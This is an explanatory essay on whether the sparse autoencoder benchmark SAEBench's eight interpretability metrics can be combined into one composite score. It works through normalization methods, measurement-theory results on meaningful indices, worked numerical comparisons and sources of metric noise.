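# Composite scores for interpretability benchmarks: combining metrics that differ in scale and noise

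## What interpretability benchmarks measure, and why SAEBench gives no overall score

A composite score combines several metrics into one number by a stated rule. A university league table, for example, ranks universities by the total of their figures for research, teaching and so on. An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on tools for reading the inside of neural networks. It produces several metrics because no single one is enough to show whether such a tool works. Some benchmarks report these metrics without combining them. The best-known example is SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and how good the reasons for leaving out an overall score are depends a lot on what each metric measures.

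### Sparse autoencoders and the missing ground truth

A neural network learns millions or billions of numbers from data, and nobody assigns a role to any of them. Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, and they build on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning.

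When a language model reads a text, each layer holds an activation for every token (a word or a piece of one). The activation is a vector, 2,304 numbers long in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google on which much SAE benchmarking runs. Looking at one of those numbers alone seldom helps, since it tends to move with many unrelated things in the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

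$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The encoder $W_E$ turns $x$ into a much longer vector $h$, and the function ReLU sets every negative entry of $h$ to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, active on some inputs and silent on the rest. The decoder $W_D$ holds one direction per latent; it multiplies each direction by the latent's activity and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts the weights so as to shrink

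$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1,$$

that is, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, with $\lambda$ as the exchange rate between the two. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token; lower means sparser. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and aimed at L0 values from 20 to 640. With 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80, about one latent in 800 is active on a given token, few enough for a person to look through.

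Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept that the model itself uses, but they cannot check this directly. They can score an image classifier against human labels, but activations have no such labels because nobody knows which concepts a language model represents or how many there are. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the field works with proxies because these "true features" are unknown.

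Good reconstruction cannot replace the missing labels. Principal component analysis, a classical method for re-expressing data along new axes, reconstructs activations perfectly, but its representation has about as many active numbers as the original. Karvonen and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would need a separate latent for every activation, so a reader would learn nothing general from it.

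Sparsity can also favor the wrong dictionary in more ordinary cases. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both would fire on "short", and one of them is redundant. The SAE gets sparser if the "short" latent also encodes the first-letter information and the "starts with S" latent stops firing on that word. That latent then fires on words that start with S, with some exceptions that no one would guess. This is called feature absorption, and an SAE that has it can do better on the training objective than one that does not.

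Researchers have also tested SAEs in settings where the ground truth is known, such as models that play board games. Chanin uses synthetic activations mixed from 16,384 known directions, so a trained dictionary can be compared with the real one. Researchers can use such tests to identify bad metrics but, as Chanin concedes, not to confirm that a metric is good for language models.

### The eight metrics

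SAEBench was a response to this situation, and Chanin, one of its authors, calls it the de facto standard. A beta version came out in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025, with results for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEBench argues that, without one ideal metric, a diverse set gives the best picture. It groups its metrics under four headings: reconstruction (loss recovered), interpretability (automated interpretability), concept detection (sparse probing and absorption) and disentanglement (four metrics that test whether separate concepts sit in separate latents).

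| Metric | What goes in | What the benchmark computes | Range and better direction | Zero means | One means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Web text, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations | Share of the model's predictive performance that survives the swap | 0 to 1, higher | No better than setting the activations to zero | As good as the original activations |
| Automated interpretability | 1,000 randomly chosen latents and texts that activate them | Accuracy of a language model that predicts, from a written description of a latent, which texts activate it | 0 to 1, higher | Every prediction wrong | Every prediction right |
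| k-sparse probing | 35 yes/no tasks from five labelled datasets | Test accuracy of a linear classifier that sees only the k most relevant latents | 0 to 1, higher | Every test case wrong | Every test case right |
| RAVEL | Prompts about cities and Nobel laureates | Mean of "cause" (the edited attribute changes) and "isolation" (the others stay) | 0 to 1, higher | No target changes, all else does | Every target changes, nothing else does |
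| Feature absorption | Tokens made of English letters; the concept is the first letter | Share of the SAE's first-letter information that sits outside the main latents for that letter | 0 to 1, lower; charts show one minus the score | No absorption | Other latents carry all of it |
| Unlearning | Questions on dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects | Lowest biology accuracy at which accuracy on the rest stays above 0.99 | 0 to 1, lower; the published score runs the other way | The model misses every biology question | The model still answers all of them |
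| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Biographies and product reviews, plus a deliberately biased classifier | Share of the accuracy lost to the bias that returns after switching off latents | No fixed limits, higher | Accuracy does not move | The whole loss returns |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Biographies and reviews in several classes, one classifier per class | Accuracy drop on the targeted class minus the drop on the others | −1 to 1, higher | Equal damage, or none | Target falls from always right to always wrong, others untouched |

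Three of these need a formula. Loss recovered compares three values of the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $H^*$ is the loss when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. For example, if these losses were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score would be 7.6 / 8.0 = 0.95. The score usually falls between 0 and 1, but it is negative if the reconstruction raises the loss more than zeroing the activations does.

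SCR and TPP come from an earlier paper. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, took over a method in which a person removes a bias from a classifier by switching off suspicious latents, and automated it. For SCR one takes biographies of, say, professors and nurses, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two apart on male professors and female nurses only. The classifier can get by on gender, and on a balanced set of biographies it does poorly. The next step is to find the latents that carry gender. Each latent gets an attribution score,

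$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}),$$

the match between the latent's direction $d$ and the weights $P$ of a classifier trained for gender, times the difference in the latent's mean activity between the two genders. The benchmark sets the highest-scoring latents to zero and tests the biased classifier again:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

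$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the intervention, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the oracle reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. The score is negative when switching off the latents lowers accuracy.

TPP drops the need for a bias. Take $m$ classes, for instance professions, with one yes/no classifier each. For class $i$, set its most relevant latents to zero and look at what happens to every classifier $j$, whose accuracy goes from $A_j$ to $A_{i,j}$:

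$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The TPP score is high when the damage is confined to the targeted class. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues write both differences in the reverse order, which would give a good SAE a negative score. The published scores are positive, consistent with Chanin's description of the metric as the drop on the target minus the drop on the rest. A classifier reduced to chance on balanced data has lost at most 0.5 in accuracy, so a TPP score of 1 is ordinarily unattainable.

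Scores on the remaining metrics also depend on how the tests are designed. In the automated interpretability test, a language model uses a description of each latent to predict which of 14 texts activate it. Ten of the texts are drawn at random, so "does not activate" is usually a good guess even when the description is useless. RAVEL takes a prompt about Paris, copies in selected latent values from Tokyo, and checks whether the model now gives Japan as the country but still gives French as the language. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on cause (whether the country changes) and 1 on isolation (whether the language stays the same), for a mean of 0.5. A heavily supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained for comparison reached 0.87, so the practical maximum is somewhere below 1. The unlearning test forces latents that fire on biology text to negative values, using 16 combinations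 of settings, and reports only the best result among those that leave other knowledge almost intact.

A single metric name can also cover several numbers. SCR and TPP scores depend on how many latents are switched off. The SAEBench paper reports results for 5 to 500 latents and emphasizes 20, whereas Chanin treats 10 as standard. Sparse probing has a version for each k. The current software package, *SAE Bench*, also lists a second form of sparse probing, which according to Chanin uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin's audit counts every such setting separately and so has 34 metrics for one group of SAEs.

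### Composites and profiles

A profile is the set of a tool's metric values reported side by side, without merging. A composite starts from the same values and goes on. In its most common form it is a weighted sum:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \, f_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the tool's value on metric $i$, $f_i$ rescales that value to make it comparable with the others, and $w_i$ is a weight. The formula requires four choices: which metrics to include, how to rescale them, how to weight them, and how to combine them. This one uses a sum, but a product, the worst single value, or an average of ranks could be used instead.

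Building a composite involves all four choices, even if they go unstated. A plain average of the eight published scores counts disentanglement four times and reconstruction once, rescales nothing, weights every score equally, and lets a gain on one metric offset a loss on another. The choice of metrics can be as contentious as the weights. Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, leaves absorption out of the audit, arguing that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. Chanin also now advises against using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs at all, though a composite of the full 2025 list would include both.

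Sparsity adds a complication that the formula does not show. Many of the metrics change with L0, so Karvonen and colleagues tell users to train several SAEs at L0 values between 20 and 200 and compare designs across the range. Each design then has a curve of scores on each metric, and reducing that curve to a single number means picking a point on it or averaging along it. Karvonen and colleagues average once, over L0 from 40 to 200, to show how scores change with dictionary size. They caution against using that chart to compare designs, because the SAEs of different designs are spread differently over the range.

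### The refusal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first explained why SAEBench gives no overall score in *SAEBench*, a post published on the website Neuronpedia on 10 December 2024 with the beta release. They reported that no configuration was ideal and that the best SAE depended on the downstream task, so they could not merge the results "into a single number without obscuring tradeoffs". Instead, they offered a range of metrics and a browser for comparing SAEs on them.

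The 2025 paper takes a firmer position and gives more reasons. In discussing its limitations, Karvonen and colleagues write, "Metrics cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score." They give three reasons: different applications or users may prioritize different aspects, such as interpretability or reconstruction accuracy; the metrics operate on different scales; and they have different amounts of noise. Any single score would therefore need "arbitrary weighting choices that could obscure important trade-offs". The argument takes up one short paragraph, and the paper does not build a composite score to show that it fails.

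An overall score could help automated searches for better SAEs. Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) put the introduction to the post on the forum LessWrong, also under the title *SAEBench*. A reader there, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, quoted the passage declining to give an overall score and wondered whether automated AI scientists could use the metrics to search for better SAEs. Adam Karvonen thought this was a plausible early target for automated research, especially if the loop consisted only of having an idea, training, evaluating and getting a quantitative result. He estimated that six SAEs cost about a dollar to train. Such a search has to decide thousands of times whether a new SAE is better than an old one. Cirstea suggested looking for SAEs that improve on some metrics and get worse on none. This rule needs no composite score, but it can't determine whether an SAE that improves on one metric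 and gets worse on another is better overall.

The three reasons appear in the paper as a single argument. They are different kinds of claim, though, and different things would answer them.

The claim that users want different things is about values. A researcher who labels latents by hand cares whether the descriptions are accurate. Another who runs the model on the SAE's reconstructions cares about loss recovered. The two may well prefer different SAEs, because a low L0 often helps the first and a high L0 the second. They would still disagree if the metrics were perfect and on identical scales, and both would be right. But this reason applies mainly to a publisher who wants one score for everybody. A single user with a known purpose can state weights and defend them, and "arbitrary" seems too strong a word for those weights.

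Differences in scale are a measurement problem, so they would remain even if everyone wanted the same things from an SAE. Chanin ran the benchmark five times on one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The SAE averaged 0.852 on sparse probing with five latents and 0.025 on TPP with ten. Both metrics are based on accuracy and appear to run from zero to one, but their units differ, so these scores don't mean that the SAE is 34 times better at sparse probing than at TPP. The problem might be solvable if someone can find a bottom and a top for each metric that mean the same thing across all metrics.

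Noise is a statistical problem and the easiest of the three to check, by rerunning the same test on the same SAE and seeing how much the result changes. Chanin did this and found that the relative spread differs between metrics by nearly two orders of magnitude. More test data or repeated runs reduce the noise but take more compute. Unlike the other two problems, noise makes a sum uncertain rather than meaningless, and the amount of uncertainty can be calculated.

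In the formula, the weights $w_i$ reflect the disagreement over values, the functions $f_i$ deal with the problem of scales, and the measurements $x_i$ contain the noise. Weights and scales are easy to confuse because multiplying a metric by ten has the same effect on $C$ as multiplying its weight by ten. Until the scales are settled, a user who asks for equal weights therefore doesn't know how much each metric will count. This is a stronger reason to use the word "arbitrary" than the fact that tastes differ.

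SAEBench combines numbers within some of its metrics. The RAVEL score is the equally weighted mean of cause and isolation. The unlearning score combines two accuracies using a threshold, ignoring side effects up to a fixed limit and disqualifying results that exceed it. In both cases, the parts serve one stated purpose. Cause and isolation are also success rates on the same kind of edit, so a one-point gain on one can plausibly offset a one-point loss on the other. Karvonen and colleagues do not specify how many points of TPP a point of sparse probing is worth.

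## Putting metrics on a common scale

Deciding how many TPP points equal one sparse probing point requires knowing what a point represents on each metric. Measurement theory approaches this by identifying which changes to a set of numbers preserve everything they record.

### Which rescalings are harmless

A list of weights holds the same information in pounds as in kilograms. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers for decision making* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) classifies scales by which changes of this kind preserve their information, a scheme that dates back to Stevens's work in the 1940s. Mass is measured on a ratio scale. Zero means no mass, so the only permissible change is to multiply every value by the same positive constant, $x \to ax$. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, where the zero is a convention and one may also add a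 constant, $x \to ax + b$. Mineral hardness is measured on an ordinal scale. The numbers record only which mineral is harder, so any change that keeps their order is permissible.

A statement about measurements is "meaningful", in the technical sense that Roberts and colleagues use, if no rescaling permitted for the scale type changes whether it is true. "80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40 degrees" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44, a ratio of six. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, "I weigh 1,000 times what I weighed last year" is meaningful because it is false in every unit.

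A composite score combines metrics with different scales, each of which can be rescaled independently. The ranking should stay the same under all such changes, but with plain sums it often doesn't. *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (Ebert and Welsch, 2003) shows this with two polluted bodies of water. A liter from A contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended matter; a liter from B contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Adding these numbers gives 0.20 for A and 0.23 for B, so B ranks as dirtier. With both substances in milligrams, the sums are 120.08 for A and 90.14 for B, so A ranks as dirtier. Multiplying the numbers ranks B as dirtier in both cases (0.0096 for A and 0.0126 for B with the original units, 9.6 and 12.6 in milligrams).

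If accuracy is all one wants to know, it has no unit to change, because it is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. In a composite, though, accuracy stands for how good the SAE is, and accuracy above chance, the error rate or the log odds would represent that about as well. All of them rank the SAEs identically on that one metric, but they can give different rankings once other metrics are added. How freely a metric can be rescaled therefore depends on what it is supposed to measure.

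Some evidence suggests that sparse probing isn't even an interval scale of quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations, where the true directions are known, and gave each classifier 16 latents. Nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single concepts that its dictionary had room for, but the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Near the top of the metric, a large difference in quality produces almost no difference in score, and changing the unit or zero point doesn't fix this. Roberts and colleagues note that even comparing the arithmetic means of two groups measured on the same ordinal scale is meaningless in their sense, and that one has to compare medians instead.

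Roberts and colleagues cite Michell's criticism of the test, which is that the word "meaningless" encourages people to ignore statements that deserve attention, such as those that point to a measurement error. They also regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, since an index can pass and still be useless for the decision at hand.

### Four normalizations and what they assume

Normalization is the usual answer to differences in scale. Min-max normalization sets the worst tool in the comparison to 0 and the best to 1:

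$$f(x) = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Min-max scaling assumes that the distance between the worst and the best tool counts equally on every metric, whether the tools differ widely or hardly at all. Researchers use it routinely. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses it to decide which of two research ideas did better on a leaderboard. The paper applies min-max to each metric across the leaderboard's entries, inverts the metrics on which lower is better, and averages the results into a "Unified Score". The ranking by this score then supplied the correct answers for training a language model to predict which idea would win. About 85% of the benchmarks report a single metric, where min-max can't change the order. On the rest, the other entries on the leaderboard can affect which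 of two ideas wins.

The z-score measures distance from the average tool in standard deviations:

$$f(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score over the tools compared and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores. This scaling assumes that a difference of one standard deviation matters equally on every metric. When all SAEs perform nearly alike on a metric, the scaling makes its small differences count as much as large differences on other metrics, even if the small ones are mostly noise.

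Both formulas rely on statistics (the minimum and maximum, or the mean and standard deviation) that can change when new observations are added. Publishing one more SAE can therefore change the composite scores of all the earlier ones, and sometimes their order. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, considers this defect fatal for comparisons over time.

Floor-to-ceiling normalization avoids this by taking its reference points from outside the comparison:

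$$f(x) = \frac{x - F}{T - F}$$

$F$ is the floor, the score of a tool that carries no information, and $T$ is the score of a perfect tool. A result of 0.5 then means halfway from useless to perfect. This assumes that "useless" and "perfect" mean the same on every metric, and that equal steps between them are equally valuable. Welsch accepts that outside reference values solve the problem of moving data but adds that choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary.

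Loss recovered and SCR have this form by design, with the zeroed activations and the biased classifier as their floors. Their scores still depend heavily on the choice of floor. In the earlier example with losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE recovered 95% of the loss. If the benchmark replaced the activations with their average instead of zeros, and this gave a loss of 6.0, the same SAE would score 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.90, twice as far from a perfect score of 1.

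Taking logarithms is the last of the common methods:

$$f(x) = \log x$$

Taking the logarithm of each score treats equal ratios as equal gains. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean. This method requires positive scores and a scale on which zero means none of the measured quantity. It can also give too much weight to small differences between low scores. Chanin's 65k SAE scores 0.025 on TPP with ten latents and the 16k SAE scores 0.037, a ratio of about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, this gap of 0.012 counts as much as an improvement from 0.60 to 0.89 in probing accuracy.

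### A range from zero to one is not a common scale

Most SAEBench scores already lie between 0 and 1, but they may still need normalizing before they are averaged. Chanin's audit includes a test that helps check this. Chanin replaced the weights of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE with random ones and adjusted the activation threshold so that about as many latents stayed active as before (an L0 of 124.5 instead of 124.7). The scores below come from a reduced version of the benchmark, with fewer datasets and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for automated interpretability, so they are comparable with each other but not directly with the audit's other figures. The random SAE has learned nothing, so the last column rescales each score with the random SAE's score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling.

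| Metric | Random weights | Trained SAE | Trained SAE, floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.45 |
| Sparse probing, larger version, 5 latents | 0.745 | 0.881 | 0.53 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.31 |
| RAVEL | 0.291 | 0.697 | 0.57 |
| SCR, 10 latents | −0.002 | 0.208 | 0.21 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.04 |

A plain average of the six scores is 0.41 for the random SAE and 0.58 for the trained one. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that an SAE with random weights performs about 70% as well as a trained one. Chanin makes a similar point about the two probing metrics, where a casual user could mistake a random projection for a weak but meaningful SAE.

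The floor is high in the automated interpretability test because a judge who always answers "does not activate" is right in about 10 / 14 = 0.71 of cases, close to the random SAE's score. It is high in sparse probing because each random latent is still a mixture of the activation's entries and so carries some information about the text, and the test picks the five most useful latents from more than 16,000. SCR and TPP have floors near zero because they measure a change, and switching off random latents changes little that is specific to the concept.

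The metrics' floors don't affect how a weighted sum ranks the tools. Subtracting 0.694 from every tool's automated interpretability score, for example, leaves the order of the composites unchanged. The range between floor and ceiling does matter, because it determines how much each metric can move the composite. Going from useless to perfect adds about 0.31 points on automated interpretability and 1.00 on SCR. Averaging the raw scores with equal weights therefore gives SCR more than three times the influence of automated interpretability, at least if "useless" and "perfect" are the right reference points.

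A normalized score depends on which useless SAE sets the floor. Chanin kept a trained SAE's encoder but shuffled its decoder's directions, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The shuffled SAE cannot reconstruct anything, yet it scores 0.857 on sparse probing and 0.790 on automated interpretability, the same as the intact SAE within noise, because neither metric uses the decoder. Its score drops to −0.002 on SCR and 0.290 on RAVEL. With the shuffled SAE as the floor, the trained SAE's normalized probing score would be less than 0.01, instead of the 0.45 it gets with a different floor.

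The reference score for RAVEL is similarly ambiguous. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, but the random SAE scores only 0.291, presumably because its poor reconstruction disturbs everything. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues use a different reference, a classifier that reads entries of the activation directly and scores 0.65.

Ceilings are also hard to establish. On RAVEL, nobody has shown that the supervised method's 0.87 is the highest possible score. For SCR, the formula sets the ceiling at 1. Chanin tested this on the synthetic data by building a perfect SAE from the true directions, with exactly the right latents active. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents, so a higher SCR score in that range doesn't indicate that an SAE is closer to perfect.

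### One pair of SAEs under five normalizations

The choice of normalization can decide which SAE wins. The audit evaluates two public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 65,000 latents and one with about 16,000, in the full configuration:

| Metric | 65k SAE | 16k SAE | Leader and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.696 | 65k by 0.010 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 | 65k by 0.019 |
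| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.287 | 16k by 0.113 |

Chanin does not combine these scores. The composites below are calculated from the published means, with equal weights on the metrics. The last column gives the SCR weight below which the 65k SAE would rank first, if the other two metrics split the remaining weight equally.

| Normalization | 65k SAE | 16k SAE | 65k wins if SCR's weight is below |
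|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.573 | 0.601 | 11% |
| Min-max over the pair | 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% |
| z-score over the pair | 0.33 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Floor to ceiling | 0.455 | 0.467 | 26% |
| Logarithm (geometric mean) | 0.469 | 0.547 | 4% |

For the raw scores, the threshold in the last column follows from setting the two sides equal. With weight $w$ on SCR, the 65k SAE leads when

$$\frac{1-w}{2}\,(0.010 + 0.019) > 0.113\,w,$$

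which gives $w < 0.0145 / 0.1275 \approx 0.11$. At equal weights SCR has 33%, so its one large gap outweighs the two small ones. With only two tools, min-max and the z-score discard the size of the gaps altogether. Each metric becomes a single vote, and the 65k SAE wins two to one. The floor-to-ceiling row uses the random SAE's scores as floors, 0.87 as the ceiling for RAVEL and 1 for the other two. It is only rough, because those floors come from the reduced configuration.

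The min-max result is also sensitive to which SAEs are included. Suppose a third SAE joins the comparison with scores of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.15, worse than both others on all three metrics. It lowers the minimum of every metric, and the composites become 0.73 for the 65k SAE and 0.94 for the 16k SAE, which reverses their original order.

Even with a fixed normalization, the scores can change with a metric's settings. With 500 latents switched off instead of ten, the 65k SAE scores 0.351 on SCR and the 16k SAE scores 0.302, a gap that noise could produce. The 65k SAE then leads on all three metrics, so it wins under any normalization that preserves the order.

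When no normalization is clearly right, Welsch suggests computing many indices with different normalizations and combining rules, then reporting how often each result occurs. Here the 16k SAE wins under three of the five methods. Reporting that count shows the uncertainty, but three out of five is not a probability, because the methods are not independent. For two tools, the z-score only repeats min-max, and dropping it would change the count to three out of four.

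### What Ebert and Welsch proved

Some ways of combining metrics need no normalization, because they pass the test of permitted rescalings by construction. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which ones do. They treat an index as a way of ranking states of the environment and require that the ranking stay the same under every permitted rescaling of the variables. They also require continuity, meaning that tiny changes in the measurements don't make the ranking jump, and monotonicity. In its weak form monotonicity means that an improvement never counts against a state, and in its strong form that every improvement counts in its favor. Welsch's later survey sets out the results by type of scale, and the main ones are these:

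| Type of scale | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|
| Interval, each metric with its own unit and zero | By one metric alone |
| Interval, separate zeros but a common unit | By a weighted sum |
| Ratio, positive values, each metric with its own unit | By a weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio, with a common unit | Many, including weighted sums and geometric means |

Ebert and Welsch call the ranking in the first row dictatorial, a term from voting theory, because one metric decides the order and the others cannot overturn it. Under strong monotonicity, no ranking, even a dictatorial one, meets the conditions.

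One can see why from a case with two metrics. Let SAE A lead on the first and SAE B on the second. If each metric has an arbitrary unit and zero, a permitted rescaling can turn a lead of any size into a lead of any other size. The verdict can't depend on how large the leads are, then, only on who holds them. Suppose the verdict is that A is at least as good as B. Now let A's lead on the first metric shrink. The verdict stays the same at every step, and by continuity it still stands when the lead reaches zero. At that point A ties on the first metric and loses on the second, and still isn't worse than B. So B's lead on the second metric counts for nothing, and the first metric is the dictator. (If the verdict had gone to B, the same argument would make the second metric the dictator.)

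A weighted sum is legitimate once the metrics share a unit, even if their zeros differ. For SAEBench, someone would have to state and defend how much of one metric is worth a given amount of another. Floor-to-ceiling normalization is one proposal. It treats the full range of every metric as worth the same, so the composite's ranking is only as good as that assumption.

The geometric mean needs no exchange rate:

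$$G = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}$$

Multiplying one metric by a constant $a$ multiplies every tool's $G$ by $a^{w_i}$, so the order stays the same. This is why the product gave consistent results for the two bodies of water. Someone must still choose the weights, which are the exponents $w_i$. Welsch takes them as given throughout, so the theorem determines the form of the index but not how much each metric should count.

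The geometric mean is a poor fit for SAEBench because it requires positive values and a true zero on every metric. SCR, TPP and loss recovered can all go negative, as SCR did for the random SAE. Sparse probing and automated interpretability are always positive in practice, but a zero on either means that every answer was wrong, and even an uninformative tool would score higher than that. Subtracting each metric's floor first would give a more sensible zero. However, an SAE at the floor on one metric would then have a composite of zero no matter how well it did on the rest, and one slightly below the floor might have no composite.

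Reporting a result as a failure rate instead of a success rate can also change a comparison of geometric means, even though both rates have a true zero. The geometric mean of the successes put the 16k SAE 17% ahead of the 65k SAE. The corresponding failures are 0.304, 0.180 and 0.713 for the 16k SAE and 0.294, 0.161 and 0.826 for the 65k SAE, and both geometric means are 0.339 to three decimal places. The theorem doesn't apply here because turning successes into failures isn't multiplication by a constant. Such conversions are ordinary, and SAEBench makes one for absorption in its own charts.

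The same problem arises when an index mixes types of scale. Welsch considers water quality indices that combine temperature, which is on an interval scale, with amounts of pollutants, which are on ratio scales. The only consistent ranking uses one of the two and ignores the other. Likewise, if one metric in an SAE composite has an arbitrary unit and zero, combining it with a few ratio-scale metrics doesn't solve the problem.

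Many published indices ignore these conditions. Welsch lists six environmental indices whose pairings of normalizations and combining rules he describes as largely unsystematic. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2006) surveys the sustainability indices that governments use and concludes that they fail fundamental scientific requirements. That so many respectable institutions average incomparable things shows at least that there is demand for a single number. Some take it as a sign that the practice works well enough, but it is hard to tell whether the rankings are right because there is usually nothing to check them against.

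### Geometric means in computer benchmarks

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s about how to summarize a machine's speed over several test programs. They customarily divided each running time by that of a reference machine and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, showed that the winner could depend on the choice of reference machine, and recommended the geometric mean for normalized results.

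The arithmetic mean of ratios can change which machine looks faster depending on which one is the reference. For example, machine A runs one program in 2 seconds and another in 400, while machine B takes 8 seconds and 100. Relative to A, B's times are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125, so B looks more than twice as slow. Relative to B, A's times are 0.25 and 4, so A looks more than twice as slow. The geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is 1, so the machines tie whichever one is the reference.

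James Smith argued in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that a single number for speed should follow total running time rather than be chosen for consistency, because people care how long they wait. Machine A takes 402 seconds to run both programs, and B takes 108. For anyone who runs each program once, B is almost four times as fast, but the geometric mean does not show this. If a user runs the short program a thousand times a day and the long one once, A is faster, and total time weighted by how often each program runs shows this too.

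Smith seems to me to be right about computers, where seconds on one program and seconds on another come out of the same day.

His argument depends on a quantity like total time, though, and no obvious equivalent underlies SAEBench's metrics. Without one, the geometric mean's consistency has some value, but it is little help in choosing which SAE to use.

### Looking for a natural common unit

The most promising common unit is the bit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations from one person to another and look for the SAE that gives the shortest accurate message. On images of handwritten digits, they found that latents for line segments did better by this standard than latents that memorized whole digits or represented tiny fragments.

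In a rough count of bits, the sender must name each active latent and give its strength. Naming one of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits, and naming one of 65,536 takes 16. If the strength takes 8 bits, a 16k SAE with an L0 of 80 needs 80 × 22 = 1,760 bits per token. A 65k SAE uses 24 bits per active latent, so at equal reconstruction error it needs an L0 of about 73 to match that total. The count also rules out the SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1, because naming its one active latent takes more bits as the dictionary grows.

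Measuring width and sparsity in bits puts them on one scale, and reconstruction error can be included by counting the bits needed to correct it. The result still depends on how precisely the sender chooses to transmit. Karvonen and colleagues mention that members of their team explored an evaluation of this kind, but it is not among the eight published metrics.

The other metrics are harder to convert. One can express the prediction loss of the model or a classifier in bits, but a bit saved in describing an activation is not obviously worth a bit of worse prediction. Welsch gives an example from water pollution. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilize water, and one can measure both in kilotons. Adding the kilotons would still be wrong, because a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen. Their measured effects on the water make the two comparable, and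 once the ten-to-one ratio is known, the choice of unit no longer matters.

For SAEs, the equivalent would be to measure how each metric affects something a user cares about, such as the hours it takes to find out why a model gave a wrong answer. Nobody has published such a conversion for the SAEBench metrics. Welsch points out that finding the right weights for natural and man-made capital requires the knowledge about sustainability that the index was supposed to supply. SAE benchmarks would have the same problem, since anyone who had measured how much each SAE helps with the task could rank the SAEs by that measurement.

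## How noisy each metric is

Converting the metrics to one unit would not make them more precise. The most detailed evidence on how noisy they are comes from Chanin's May 2026 audit of six SAEBench evaluations.

### Where the noise comes from

An SAEBench evaluation involves random choices, such as which latents to describe. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines all of these choices. Reseed noise is the spread in one SAE's scores across several seeds, which shows how much the score depends on these choices.

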